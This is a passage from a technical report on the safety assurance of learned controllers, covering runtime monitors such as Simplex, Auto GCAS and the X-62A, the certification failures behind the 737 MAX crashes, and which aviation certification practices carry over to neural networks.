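
Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a related method on the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force uses for research. Their software continually simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and finds the smallest safety margin, h, that the aircraft would have during it. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

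command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the backup begins to take over. If β were 0.01 per metre, the backup would have 5% of the control at a margin of 300 metres, 37% at 100 metres and all of it at zero.

In September 2024, the system completed all 14 test points over five flights. It was supervising a human pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits, so the tests do not show how it would work with a learned controller. The aircraft stayed between its altitude limits and out of the forbidden airspace, but the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the model of the aircraft's response was too simple. The model also ignored wind and treated the aircraft as a single point.

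The tests also showed some performance drawbacks. The system began to intervene fairly far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing towards it. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the backup more control, but chose to leave the pilot more authority.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The strongest evidence from regular service comes from the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, it uses GPS and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it takes over at the last instant, rolls the aircraft upright and climbs. ASTM uses ground-collision avoidance as an example of run-time assurance in which the pilot is the unproved component.

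Air Combat Command reports that one student pilot lost consciousness from high g-forces and was less than four seconds from hitting the ground. The system rolled the F-16 upright, pulled up at 5 g and levelled off.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counts 12 saves involving 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Flying an intact aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths, and AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these.

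Earlier warning systems had failed to reduce such crashes. The F-16 had six of them before Auto GCAS, but its accident rate per flight hour had not changed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A warning could not help an unconscious pilot. The systems also often warned too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* explains that the developers of Auto GCAS therefore made avoiding nuisance warnings a higher priority than recovering the aircraft. A monitor can't protect pilots who have switched it off. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, later adjustments to the predictions, recoveries and altitude buffers were intended to widen the protection and make nuisance activations less likely.

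Auto GCAS handles a simpler problem than a car's monitor would. The ground does not move, a map shows where it is, and a fighter can usually climb away from it. The system does not depend on what the pilot sees. It would not detect a new mast that was missing from its map, and it is not designed to prevent collisions between aircraft.

### Learned flight control on the X-62A

The X-62A has also flown with learned controllers. In late 2022, the US military research agency DARPA and the Air Force installed AI software that had learned air combat in billions of simulations. In September 2023, the X-62A flew a mock dogfight under the software's control against a human pilot in an F-16. In these tests, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

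The X-62A has a monitor, proven in the late 1990s, that checks more than 200 limits. The Air Current says that when the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The test team left this system unchanged when they added the AI. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said the trips protected the aircraft so well that every flight counted as low risk.

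The fixed monitor let the team experiment quickly. Edwards reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems on the first flights but some differences from the simulations. Those differences are a good reason to keep a monitor even when a controller has done well in simulation.

The pilots never had to take control from the AI in the run-up to the dogfights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. DARPA also says that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight (Breaking Defense, 2024). Both statements are encouraging, but without a count of safety trips it is hard to tell how much of this record is due to the AI and how much to the monitor. The final backup was a trained pilot in the cockpit, which a driverless car does not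 have.

### Tests on robots and simulated cars

Nesti and colleagues built two Simplex systems with neural controllers. The first balanced a pendulum upright. Its monitor calculated an instability index that was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup was guaranteed to recover. The backup took over when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network only when the index fell to 0.1, which prevented rapid switching. After someone pushed the pendulum, the pendulum began to lose its balance under the network's control, and the backup restored it.

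A monitor of this kind should check the predicted next state, because one bad command could move the machine out of the recoverable region before the next check. Nesti and colleagues left this step out to save computing time. Leaving it out caused no failures in their tests, partly because their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, but they advise other designers to include it.

Their second system was a small rover driving down a corridor. Its monitor used lidar distances to define three zones around the rover. The backup limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second in the outermost zone and 1 metre per second in the middle zone, and in the innermost zone it stopped the rover until a person approved restarting. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the system triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds of detecting it. The monitor also kept the rover from crashing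 when the researchers simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands.

These results are better evidence that the switching logic works than that the monitor is independent. The network steered by the same processed lidar distances that the monitor used, so a lidar fault could have given both wrong distances. The researchers kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor only about two metres wide.

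Bansal and colleagues measured the effects of false stops in a driving simulator. Their monitor uses geometry to detect obstacles in lidar data. It is guaranteed to detect any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance, and this guarantee determines the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. The researchers made an end-to-end driving network miss an obstacle, first in the car's own lane and then beside it. Each system drove ten times in each situation.

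| System | Crashes, obstacle in lane | Finished route, obstacle beside lane | Average time when finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| With plain monitor | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| With monitor that uses lane data | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Without lane data, the monitor prevented every crash but also stopped the car for a harmless obstacle nine times out of ten. Adding lane data reduced these needless stops to three in ten, because the monitor could ease off the accelerator instead of braking for most obstacles outside the lane. Successful runs still took almost 50% longer than with the network alone.

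In a separate simulation, the monitor sent the obstacle's position to a planner that could change the car's route. The car then completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. All these tests assumed working sensors and stationary obstacles.

### When no backup is safe

The first objection to Simplex is that some states have no safe backup. If a child steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second, no switching rule can stop the car in time. The monitor therefore has to act earlier, by limiting the car's speed. If parked cars hide everything beyond 26 metres, the braking rule allows only about 15 metres per second, and less with a safety margin. This works only if the monitor can measure how far ahead the road is visible.

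Stopping is also not always safe, as the Cruise and Waymo incidents showed, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. Its backup controller has to keep it flying, perhaps without the sensors whose failure triggered the switch. On Air France 447, a backup controller would have had to fly without reliable airspeed readings.

### When the switch itself does harm

A correct switch to the backup controller can still endanger other people. In the braking example, another driver might be following 20 metres behind the car, also at 20 metres per second. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the driver does the same 1.5 seconds later, the driver hits the car at a relative speed of about 9 metres per second (20 mph). If the car had instead started braking 77 metres from the obstacle, at 3 metres per second squared, and the driver had reacted in the same way, the gap would never have fallen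 below 13 metres. Gradual methods such as barrier functions are therefore usually better than a last-moment switch, if the sensors can detect the obstacle early enough.

A switch triggered by bad data can be dangerous. Qantas flight 72 dived when its stall protections, which work much like a runtime monitor, responded to a false angle-of-attack reading. ASTM requires designers to prevent harmful jolts during a switch and to check incoming data, and it recommends preventing frequent switching. But a plausible false reading can pass those checks, so the backup's authority should also be limited, like that of any function that can move the machine.

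### False alarms

Monitors that intervene too often are probably the most serious practical problem. Shoker, Yasmin and Esteves-Verissimo (2024) argue in *Savvy* that designs like Simplex tend to be too conservative and give up much of the benefit of AI. They propose networks that give a rough answer, such as "obstacle" instead of "elephant", when time is short, but they had not tested the idea when the paper was written.

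Even a very low rate of false alarms can cause frequent needless braking across a fleet. A monitor that checks ten times a second and gives a false alarm once in a million checks will brake a car needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would brake needlessly 1,440 times a day. A company under pressure to reduce these events may weaken the monitor, as Uber did when it delayed hard braking in its test cars.

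ASTM recommends that designers specify an acceptable false alarm rate but gives no figure. This is reasonable, because a needless climb by a fighter and a needless stop on a motorway have very different consequences. Auto GCAS shows that designers can make a monitor acceptable by having it act late. This is harder in cars, because braking late means braking hard. A graded response and better information about the scene are more promising for cars, as the simulation with lane data suggests.

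### Hazards without a simple rule

Some hazards are hard to express as a limit on speed or distance. A rule such as "do not pass a school bus with its stop arms out" is simple to write, but the monitor has to recognise the bus and the stop arms, which usually requires another learned model. Developers can use a second network as a monitor, but they lose the proof that makes Simplex attractive and have to measure how often the two networks make the same mistakes.

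Bansal and colleagues' guarantee covers only stationary obstacles and those moving away from the car, so it would not cover a pedestrian crossing the road, as in the Uber crash. Engineers could assume in a reachability analysis that any pedestrian may step into the road at any moment, but the car would then have to drive very slowly on busy streets.

Designers can also leave an easily measured hazard out of a monitor. The X-62A lost speed rapidly in some of Singletary and colleagues' tests because the software limited altitude, position and g-force but not certain angles. Limiting those angles too would have helped to prevent the loss of speed.

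Supporters of Simplex can reply that a monitor can be worth having even if it does not cover every hazard. That is true as long as developers do not treat a proof about one hazard as evidence that the whole machine is safe.

### Which functions suit the design

A runtime monitor suits a function if engineers can define the danger in quantities that independent sensors measure, and if a safe backup controller exists wherever the machine operates.

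| Function | What the monitor must know | Backup | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping an aircraft clear of the ground | Position, flight path and terrain | Climb | Good |
| Keeping an aircraft within airspace and altitude limits | Position, height and speed | Level turn | Good |
| Avoiding stationary obstacles | Distance, speed and available braking | Brake | Good, if the car limits its speed to what its sensors can support |
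| Avoiding people who may cross | Distance and likely movement | Slow down early | Partial |
| Obeying a school bus or police officer | The meaning of a signal | Stop and wait | Poor, because the monitor needs learned perception |
| Deciding whether to move after a collision | Where everybody is, including under the car | Stay stopped | Poor for permitting movement, good for preventing it |

For functions that runtime monitors suit poorly, developers need direct evidence about the learned model. A monitor can still enforce physical limits, such as keeping a car at walking pace near a school bus that the network has detected, but it cannot correct the network if the network misclassifies the bus as a truck.

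## How safety certification works and what the 737 MAX crashes showed

Before a regulator certifies an airliner to carry passengers, the manufacturer has to show that each dangerous failure is rare enough given the harm it could cause. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, less than two years before the first crash. Investigators later found that the approval of MCAS, the function that repeatedly pushed the nose down in both accidents, depended heavily on an untested assumption about how pilots would respond.

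### From a function to an approval

Certification follows roughly this order, though engineers repeat steps when the design changes:

1. The manufacturer defines what a function should do, such as landing the aircraft automatically.
2. Engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment. They list the ways the function can fail, including operating when nobody wants it to, and rank each failure by the severity of its effect.
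3. The severity sets a limit on how often the failure may occur.
4. The engineers choose an architecture (the sensors, computers and backups) that can stay within the limit.
5. They develop the software with a level of rigour that matches the severity.
6. They verify the design with tests, simulations and analysis.
7. The regulator, or company staff acting on its behalf, checks that the design complies with the rules and approves it.

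The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A*, the 1988 guidance Boeing used for the 737 MAX, describes the principle behind the third step, which is that the more severe a failure's effects would be, the less probable the failure must be.

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Usual software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or a smaller safety margin | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
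| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew close to its limits | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | A |

A fleet of 5,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates 15 million flight hours annually. A failure at the major limit would occur 150 times a year, one at the hazardous limit about three times every two years, and one at the catastrophic limit about once in 67 years. The catastrophic limit is so strict because it applies to each type of failure separately, and regulators assumed that an airliner might have about 100 such types that could each destroy it.

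For catastrophic failures, designers must also show that no single fault can cause the accident, however unlikely that fault is. Suppose a radio altimeter gives a false height once in 100,000 hours. An automatic landing system that relied on it alone would fail far too often. If the system compared two independent altimeters, both would be wrong in the same hour about once in ten billion hours (10⁻¹⁰ per hour), which is within the limit. This calculation holds only if the altimeters fail independently, and the frozen sensors on XL Airways 888T did not.

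Software doesn't wear out, so engineers cannot easily estimate a failure rate for it. Instead, the industry standard DO-178C sets more demanding objectives for software whose failure would do more harm. Level D has 26 objectives, Level C has 62 and Level A has 71. The levels also differ in how thoroughly tests must exercise the code. For the rule "if the obstacle is closer than 30 metres and the car is moving, brake", Level C requires only one test that triggers the braking, because that test runs every line. Level B also requires a test in which the car does not brake. Level A requires at least three tests, which together show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

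Compliance with DO-178C mainly shows that the code meets its requirements, so it gives little protection if the requirements are wrong. Two other standards deal with that problem. ARP4754 covers how developers set and check requirements for the whole aircraft and its systems. ARP4761 describes safety assessment methods such as fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

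### Why Boeing rated the hazard "major"

In its functional hazard assessment, Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could when it should not have moved it at all. It rated this hazard major in normal flight conditions. According to the NTSB, the rating relied on four assumptions that Boeing used for all its models:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls.
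- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would immediately trim away any heavy force on the control column.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. If they are true, the rating is reasonable, because the pilots see the trim wheel turning, feel the column getting heavier and trim back. If the movement continues, they switch off the electric motor. Handling the failure takes some effort, but the aircraft is never in serious danger.

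The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives the most detailed account of what happened to this assessment. The FAA commissioned it from a team of 28 specialists, chaired by Christopher Hart, from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016, it extended the function to low speeds and raised the largest stabiliser movement per activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5. According to the NTSB, pilots evaluated the change in a simulator and Boeing kept the "major" hazard rating. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the formal safety assessment to cover the low-speed version. Boeing still regarded high speed as the critical case. It also assumed that the crew would fully correct the trim after each false activation,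 and so concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one.

The reviewers questioned another calculation, for an MCAS failure that Boeing rated hazardous and that therefore had a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Boeing assumed a probability of 10⁻³ that the aircraft would be in the less usual flight conditions where the failure was that serious. This allowed the system itself to fail as often as once in 10,000 hours, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷. The reviewers thought the FAA guidance provided the 10⁻³ figure for choosing flight tests, not for calculating allowable failure rates. The multiplication also treats the failure and the flight conditions as independent, although an unwanted nose-down command can push an aircraft out of normal flight.

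### A simulator test without the faulty sensor

Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column forces increase and saw the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to measure the pilots' response to the movement, whatever its cause.

However, a false angle-of-attack reading affects much more than the stabiliser.

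| What the pilots experienced | Simulator test | Accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Trim wheel turning | Yes | Yes |
| Heavier control column | Yes | Yes |
| Nose dropping | Yes | Yes |
| Stick shaker warning of a stall | No | Yes |
| Alerts for disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes | No | Yes |

The pilots in the simulator faced one problem, whose symptoms pointed to the right procedure, while the accident crews first had to work out which of several alarms mattered. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how these alerts would affect pilots' responses, in the simulator or in its written analysis.

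The simulator also made part of the recovery look easier than it was. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team tried the simulator and found that it did not reproduce the force needed to turn the trim wheel by hand. That force rises with speed and with how far the aircraft is out of trim. Both were high on Ethiopian Airlines 302, where the first officer said that trimming by hand was not working.

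### The four-second pilot

Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds of an MCAS fault, taking one second to recognise it and three to react. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would then move the stabiliser only about 1.1 of the possible 2.5 degrees before the pilot stopped it.

The pilot response times that manufacturers assumed came from FAA guidance for test flights. The guidance tells test pilots, who know which fault is coming, to wait three seconds after recognising it, so that the test allows for a slower pilot. Manufacturers seem to have assumed that ordinary crews would respond within that time. The reviewers traced the three seconds back to guidance from 1968, when pilots watched their autopilots constantly, and found no studies to support it. NASA research with working airline pilots had found substantially longer times, even for events the pilots expected.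 A manufacturer had to justify the recognition time it assumed only if it was shorter than one second.

Another test used a three-second delay to check that pilots could still control an aircraft that was out of trim. Boeing used the ordinary electric trim speed of 0.2 degrees per second, which gave an error of 0.6 degrees. At the MCAS speed, the same delay would have given an error of 0.8 degrees, and even that assumes that MCAS activates only once and is corrected promptly.

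### How the assumption lowered the evidence required

The severity rating determined whether MCAS could rely on one sensor. Boeing's count of stick-shaker activations on 737s, most of them caused by false angle-of-attack readings, works out to about one per ten million flight hours (10⁻⁷ per hour).

| Rating | Limit per flight hour | False readings at about 10⁻⁷ | Could MCAS rely on one sensor? |
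|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 100 times rarer than the limit | Yes |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | At the limit | Doubtful |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 100 times too frequent | No, and the ban on single faults also rules it out |

Boeing assumed that crews would respond promptly to stop MCAS, so the design needed neither the second sensor nor the more thorough analysis. If Boeing had assumed that some crews would not stop MCAS in time, the failure would have been classified as catastrophic and the design would have needed at least a comparison between the two sensors. The design relied on pilots instead of the second sensor, but nobody had measured how reliable they were.

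MCAS did what its requirements specified, so developing its software to a higher assurance level would not have solved the problem. Even error-free code would have pushed the nose down on a false sensor reading.

Every airliner depends on its pilots to handle some failures, and the crew on the Lion Air flight the evening before the accident did regain control by using the cutout switches, though only after MCAS had activated several times. The NTSB found that the responses of all three crews differed from one another and from Boeing's assumptions. Boeing relied on pilots first for MCAS, even though its own instructions, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, told designers to remove a hazard or protect against it in the design before relying on pilots.

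### Why the approval process missed the problem

Boeing certified the MAX as a modified version of an earlier 737. For such aircraft, the rules focus on what has changed and what the change affects. MCAS was new, but it relied on angle-of-attack sensors that Boeing had carried over from the previous model. Because MCAS did not affect the sensors, the rules did not clearly require anyone to examine how the sensors affected MCAS. The review recommended that the rules clearly require this.

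A shortcut in Boeing's analysis had a similar result. Its study of combined failures covered only what it considered the worst angle-of-attack case, with one sensor lost and the other giving false readings. Boeing had already rated this case catastrophic, so it did not update the study after adding MCAS. It therefore never examined the simpler case that occurred in both accidents, with one sensor wrong and the other working.

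The FAA was also poorly placed to notice. It had delegated much of the approval work to a unit of about 1,500 people at Boeing, while its own office overseeing the company had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, then delegated those too. Boeing's descriptions of MCAS were scattered across several documents, and some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA showed signs of undue pressure. The reviewers believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

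Delegation may not have been the main fault. The Congressional Research Service notes that Europe uses similar arrangements, and the reviewers accepted that delegation can be safe with adequate oversight. The reviewers also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the rules when deciding that the MAX did not need a completely new certificate. A design can comply with every rule and still be unsafe if the rules do not anticipate how its parts will interact.

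### What the NTSB asked for and what has changed

In September 2019, the NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations (NTSB, 2019). It wanted the manufacturers of the 737 MAX and every other US-certified airliner to reconsider any safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly. Manufacturers would have to account for all the alerts that could accompany the failure, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary. The NTSB also asked the FAA to develop methods for testing such assumptions and then to require their use. The other recommendations covered better diagnostic displays and a warning to foreign regulators. Indonesia's final report repeated all seven, according to *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* by the NTSB's chairman, Sumwalt (2019).

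The Joint Authorities Technical Review went further. It recommended that the FAA re-examine every major hazard that depends mainly on pilot action, in case it could be catastrophic. It also recommended tests in which the pilots do not behave as the manufacturer assumes, for example by failing to trim the aircraft back.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a crew command, including how that system can fail. This requirement directly addresses the way information about MCAS was scattered. The act also gives the FAA more control over the company employees who approve designs on its behalf, and calls for manufacturers to have safety management systems, formal processes for finding and reducing risks. The FAA's *Safety Management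 Systems* (2024) put that last requirement into regulation.

A second rule, FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), took effect on 26 September 2024. Europe had adopted the core of these changes in October 2003, according to a passage reproduced by the US standards agency NIST. The 2019 review criticized the delay for letting manufacturers use "geriatric guidance".

AIN's *FAA Updates Certification Requirements for Safety Systems* (2024) explains that the rule aims mainly at latent failures, which go unnoticed until something else goes wrong. Suppose a main system fails once in 10,000 hours, and the chance that its backup has already failed unnoticed is one in 100,000. The combined probability is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the limit for catastrophic failures. But once the backup has failed, the chance of a catastrophic failure rises to 10⁻⁴ per hour. The new rule generally requires the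 remaining risk after a hidden failure to be no more than about 10⁻⁵ per hour, so this design would not comply.

This is an improvement, but it would probably not have stopped MCAS. The limit on latent failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, and Boeing had rated the MCAS hazard major. The rule also does not specify what pilot response time to assume. The FAA's current guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, addresses the problem more directly in a section on justifying assumptions. How much it helps will depend on whether the FAA accepts a figure from old guidance as justification or requires measurements.

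### Road vehicles: approval before or after sale

In the United States, car makers certify that their own vehicles meet NHTSA's Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and can sell them without prior approval. NHTSA can investigate afterwards. The standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, so a robotaxi could meet all of them and still drive badly.

Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, is testing the limits of this certification system. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial rides in Austin and notified NHTSA that it had certified the cars as meeting all applicable standards. The cars have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The same day, NHTSA opened an examination covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to the opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will consider how much the certification depended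 on Tesla's decision that some standards did not apply.

Tesla's position has some logic, since a rule about brake pedal placement makes little sense for a car that nobody drives. But if the manufacturer alone decides which rules apply, it can avoid a requirement by removing the equipment it covers. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, petitioned NHTSA and received approval in July 2026 (Stan, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, 2026). NHTSA is also rewriting the standards and has begun work on eight new rules, including ones on brake pedals and mirrors, but the existing standards apply until it finishes (Xinhua, *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification*, 2026).

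In mid-September, NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer questions under oath, with up to $139 million at stake (Lambert, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, 2026). The deadline was 30 October (EconoTimes, *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers*, 2026). Tesla answered all 21 questions, but the public version of its reply contains no information (Rivers, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, 2026). This secrecy is less serious than the FAA's incomplete knowledge of MCAS, because NHTSA can still read the full answers, but it prevents outside engineers from checking Tesla's reasoning. NHTSA is examining whether the car complies with the equipment standards, so even a favourable result would provide little evidence about the driving software.

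In Europe, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a vehicle model. A national authority examines the design, an independent organisation usually carries out the tests, and an approval from one EU country is valid in the others. EU rules from 2022 extend this to fully automated vehicles and require the authority to examine the manufacturer's safety analysis as well as test the vehicle.

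UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping but not robotaxis. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations has drafted a broader regulation on automated driving systems and scheduled a vote on it for June 2026. If adopted then, it would normally take effect in early 2027. Under the draft, manufacturers would have to provide a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough), have an audited safety management system, and report on vehicles in service. The forum prepared one version for countries that require type approval and another for those that rely on self-certification, such as the United States.

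Type approval is the better system for automated driving because an independent expert can find a mistake before anyone is hurt. But the 737 MAX was also approved before sale. An authority that accepts the manufacturer's assumptions about people without asking for evidence adds much less protection than one that tests those assumptions.

### Testing the human part of a safety case

Developers of learned controllers often depend on drivers or remote workers, just as Boeing depended on pilots. Suppose a driving network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and its developer assumes that drivers will correct 999 of every 1,000 errors. The developer would then calculate a rate of one crash per ten million hours. If drivers on the road missed errors as often as in the test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues, where 21 of 76 drivers crashed, the crash rate would be about 280 times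 the calculated rate. The true figure is probably lower because the experiment was deliberately difficult, but the developer can't know how much lower without measuring it.

Tests of how people respond to failures need to use realistic failures. Boeing simulated only the effect of a fault, which left out the alarms the fault would have triggered. A developer can make the same mistake by commanding a test car to swerve. A better test puts dirt on the camera or shifts its calibration, then lets the network produce its own errors and warnings. The test also has to cover many scenes, because a network may respond to the same dirty lens by braking on one street and doing nothing on the next. With hand-written code, engineers can trace which alerts a false sensor reading will trigger.

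The participants should be ordinary users. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing's test pilots were not representative of airline pilots. A company's safety drivers are even less like its customers. Participants need time to get used to the system first, and they should not know that a failure is coming.

These conditions limit how reliable a test can show people to be. If 300 people each face one surprise failure and all respond correctly, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of users would fail. Supporting a claim of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 people without a single failure. Each person can be surprised only once, because afterwards they will expect another failure. Few developers will run a test that large, so they should usually assume a modest success rate and make the machine safe enough to make up for people's errors.

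## Which certification practices carry over to neural controllers and which assumptions break

Supporting a claim of one failure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 people, and the same calculation limits what tests can show about the controller itself. For conventional aircraft software, regulators compensate for this limit with evidence about how engineers wrote and checked the code. Trained networks provide much less of this evidence, so only some certification practices still work for them.

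### How much testing a rare failure needs

Suppose a controller fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). For a failure-free test to give confidence C that the true rate is no higher than λ, this probability must be at most 1 − C, so the test must last:

T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3. The table applies this to the usual limits for aircraft failures, assuming 100 test aircraft fly day and night.

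| Severity | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 100 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 4 months |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 34 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

A single failure during the last of these tests would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If engineers then fixed the fault or retrained the network, the count would, strictly speaking, have to start again, because the earlier hours were recorded on a different controller.

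NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that nobody can test software to this standard. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) agreed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They calculated that, without other evidence, a system that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again. Simulators can easily add test hours, but those hours reveal only the failures that the simulated world can produce.

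Road vehicles have an easier target because human drivers crash fairly often. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it has a fatality rate no higher than that of human drivers in the United States. Waymo has driven about that far, though with many versions of its software.

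The limit on testing also applies to conventional software. No manufacturer tests an airliner's flight controls for 3 billion hours. DO-178C requires process evidence, such as reviews, links from requirements to code, and records of which code the tests ran, rather than a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could justify a figure like 10⁻⁹ either. A supporter of neural controllers can fairly object that regulators would be holding these controllers to a standard that conventional software never met.

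Airliners have used conventional software for decades, and coding errors have rarely caused crashes. Neural networks have almost no such record in critical aircraft functions. Several steps in the certification process are also designed to catch programmers' mistakes and would miss errors introduced during training.

### Verdicts on twelve practices

| Practice | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
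| Hazard assessment | Keep | It ranks the effect of a failure, whatever the cause |
| Limits on authority | Keep | They act on the command, regardless of the software behind it |
| Independent review | Keep | Outsiders can check data and tests as well as code |
| Configuration control | Keep, and extend to data | Changing the data changes the controller |
| Defined operating conditions | Keep, with more detail | A network is reliable only near what its data covered |
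| Requirements | Change | Engineers can state the goal but not every step |
| Robustness testing | Change | Behaviour can switch at points that nobody wrote down |
| Tool qualification | Change | A perfect training program still learns the errors in its data |
| Redundancy | Change | Separate networks can make the same errors |
| Tracing code to requirements | Breaks | No line of code corresponds to a behaviour |
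| Code coverage | Breaks | One test can run all the code |
| Reading the logic | Breaks | The logic is spread over millions of numbers |

### What carries over

Hazard assessment carries over best, because a false report that a runway is clear is equally dangerous whether it comes from a neural network or hand-written code. Engineers do have to add a type of failure in which all the hardware works but the network gives a wrong output with high confidence. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, expects developers to update the safety assessment with the network's measured test performance (concept paper on machine learning, Issue 2, March 2024).

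A draft industry standard for machine learning in aviation still requires a functional hazard assessment, and developers cannot use the standard if the result is above Level C, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation from the committee writing it. Level C usually corresponds to a "major" hazard, so a company that wants to use a network has a strong reason to rate the hazard as major, the rating Boeing gave to MCAS. Regulators should be particularly suspicious of such a rating if it depends on a pilot catching the network's errors.

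Limits on authority also carry over, provided the limiter is conventional software and engineers develop it to the level of the hazard it prevents.

Independent review still works, but reviewers need different material. EASA wants developers of safety-related systems to use test data that shares no examples with the training data. That may not be strict enough for video, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are different examples but almost the same picture. Reviewers should therefore check that no single flight or drive is split between the two sets.

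Under configuration control, engineers record which version of everything went into a product. EASA extends this to the collected data, the training and test sets, and the tools that transformed them, so correcting the label on one image counts as a change, just as editing a line of code does. EASA does not yet accept systems that keep learning in operation, because the version in use would no longer be the one that was certified.

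Conventional systems also have defined operating conditions, but a neural network's must be specified in much more detail. For a camera that guides landings, the list might include sun angle, rain, runway markings and lens vibration. EASA asks developers to state the range of each condition and any dependence between conditions, and to evaluate performance across every pair of conditions.

If there are 20 conditions with five bands each, testing every pair of conditions means covering 4,750 combinations (190 pairs, with 25 combinations of bands for each). Covering every combination of all 20 conditions would take 5²⁰ tests, or about 95 trillion. Testing pairs is therefore practical, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when low sun, a wet runway and faded markings are all present. Some conditions are also hard to list in full, and EASA concedes that nobody can codify every background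 that might appear in an image.

### What needs to change

Engineers can still write requirements for the whole system, such as that a landing system might have to find the runway from 3 kilometres away on 99.9% of daylight approaches. With conventional software, they break these into smaller requirements until each one describes a piece of code. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, acknowledges that this breakdown may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour.

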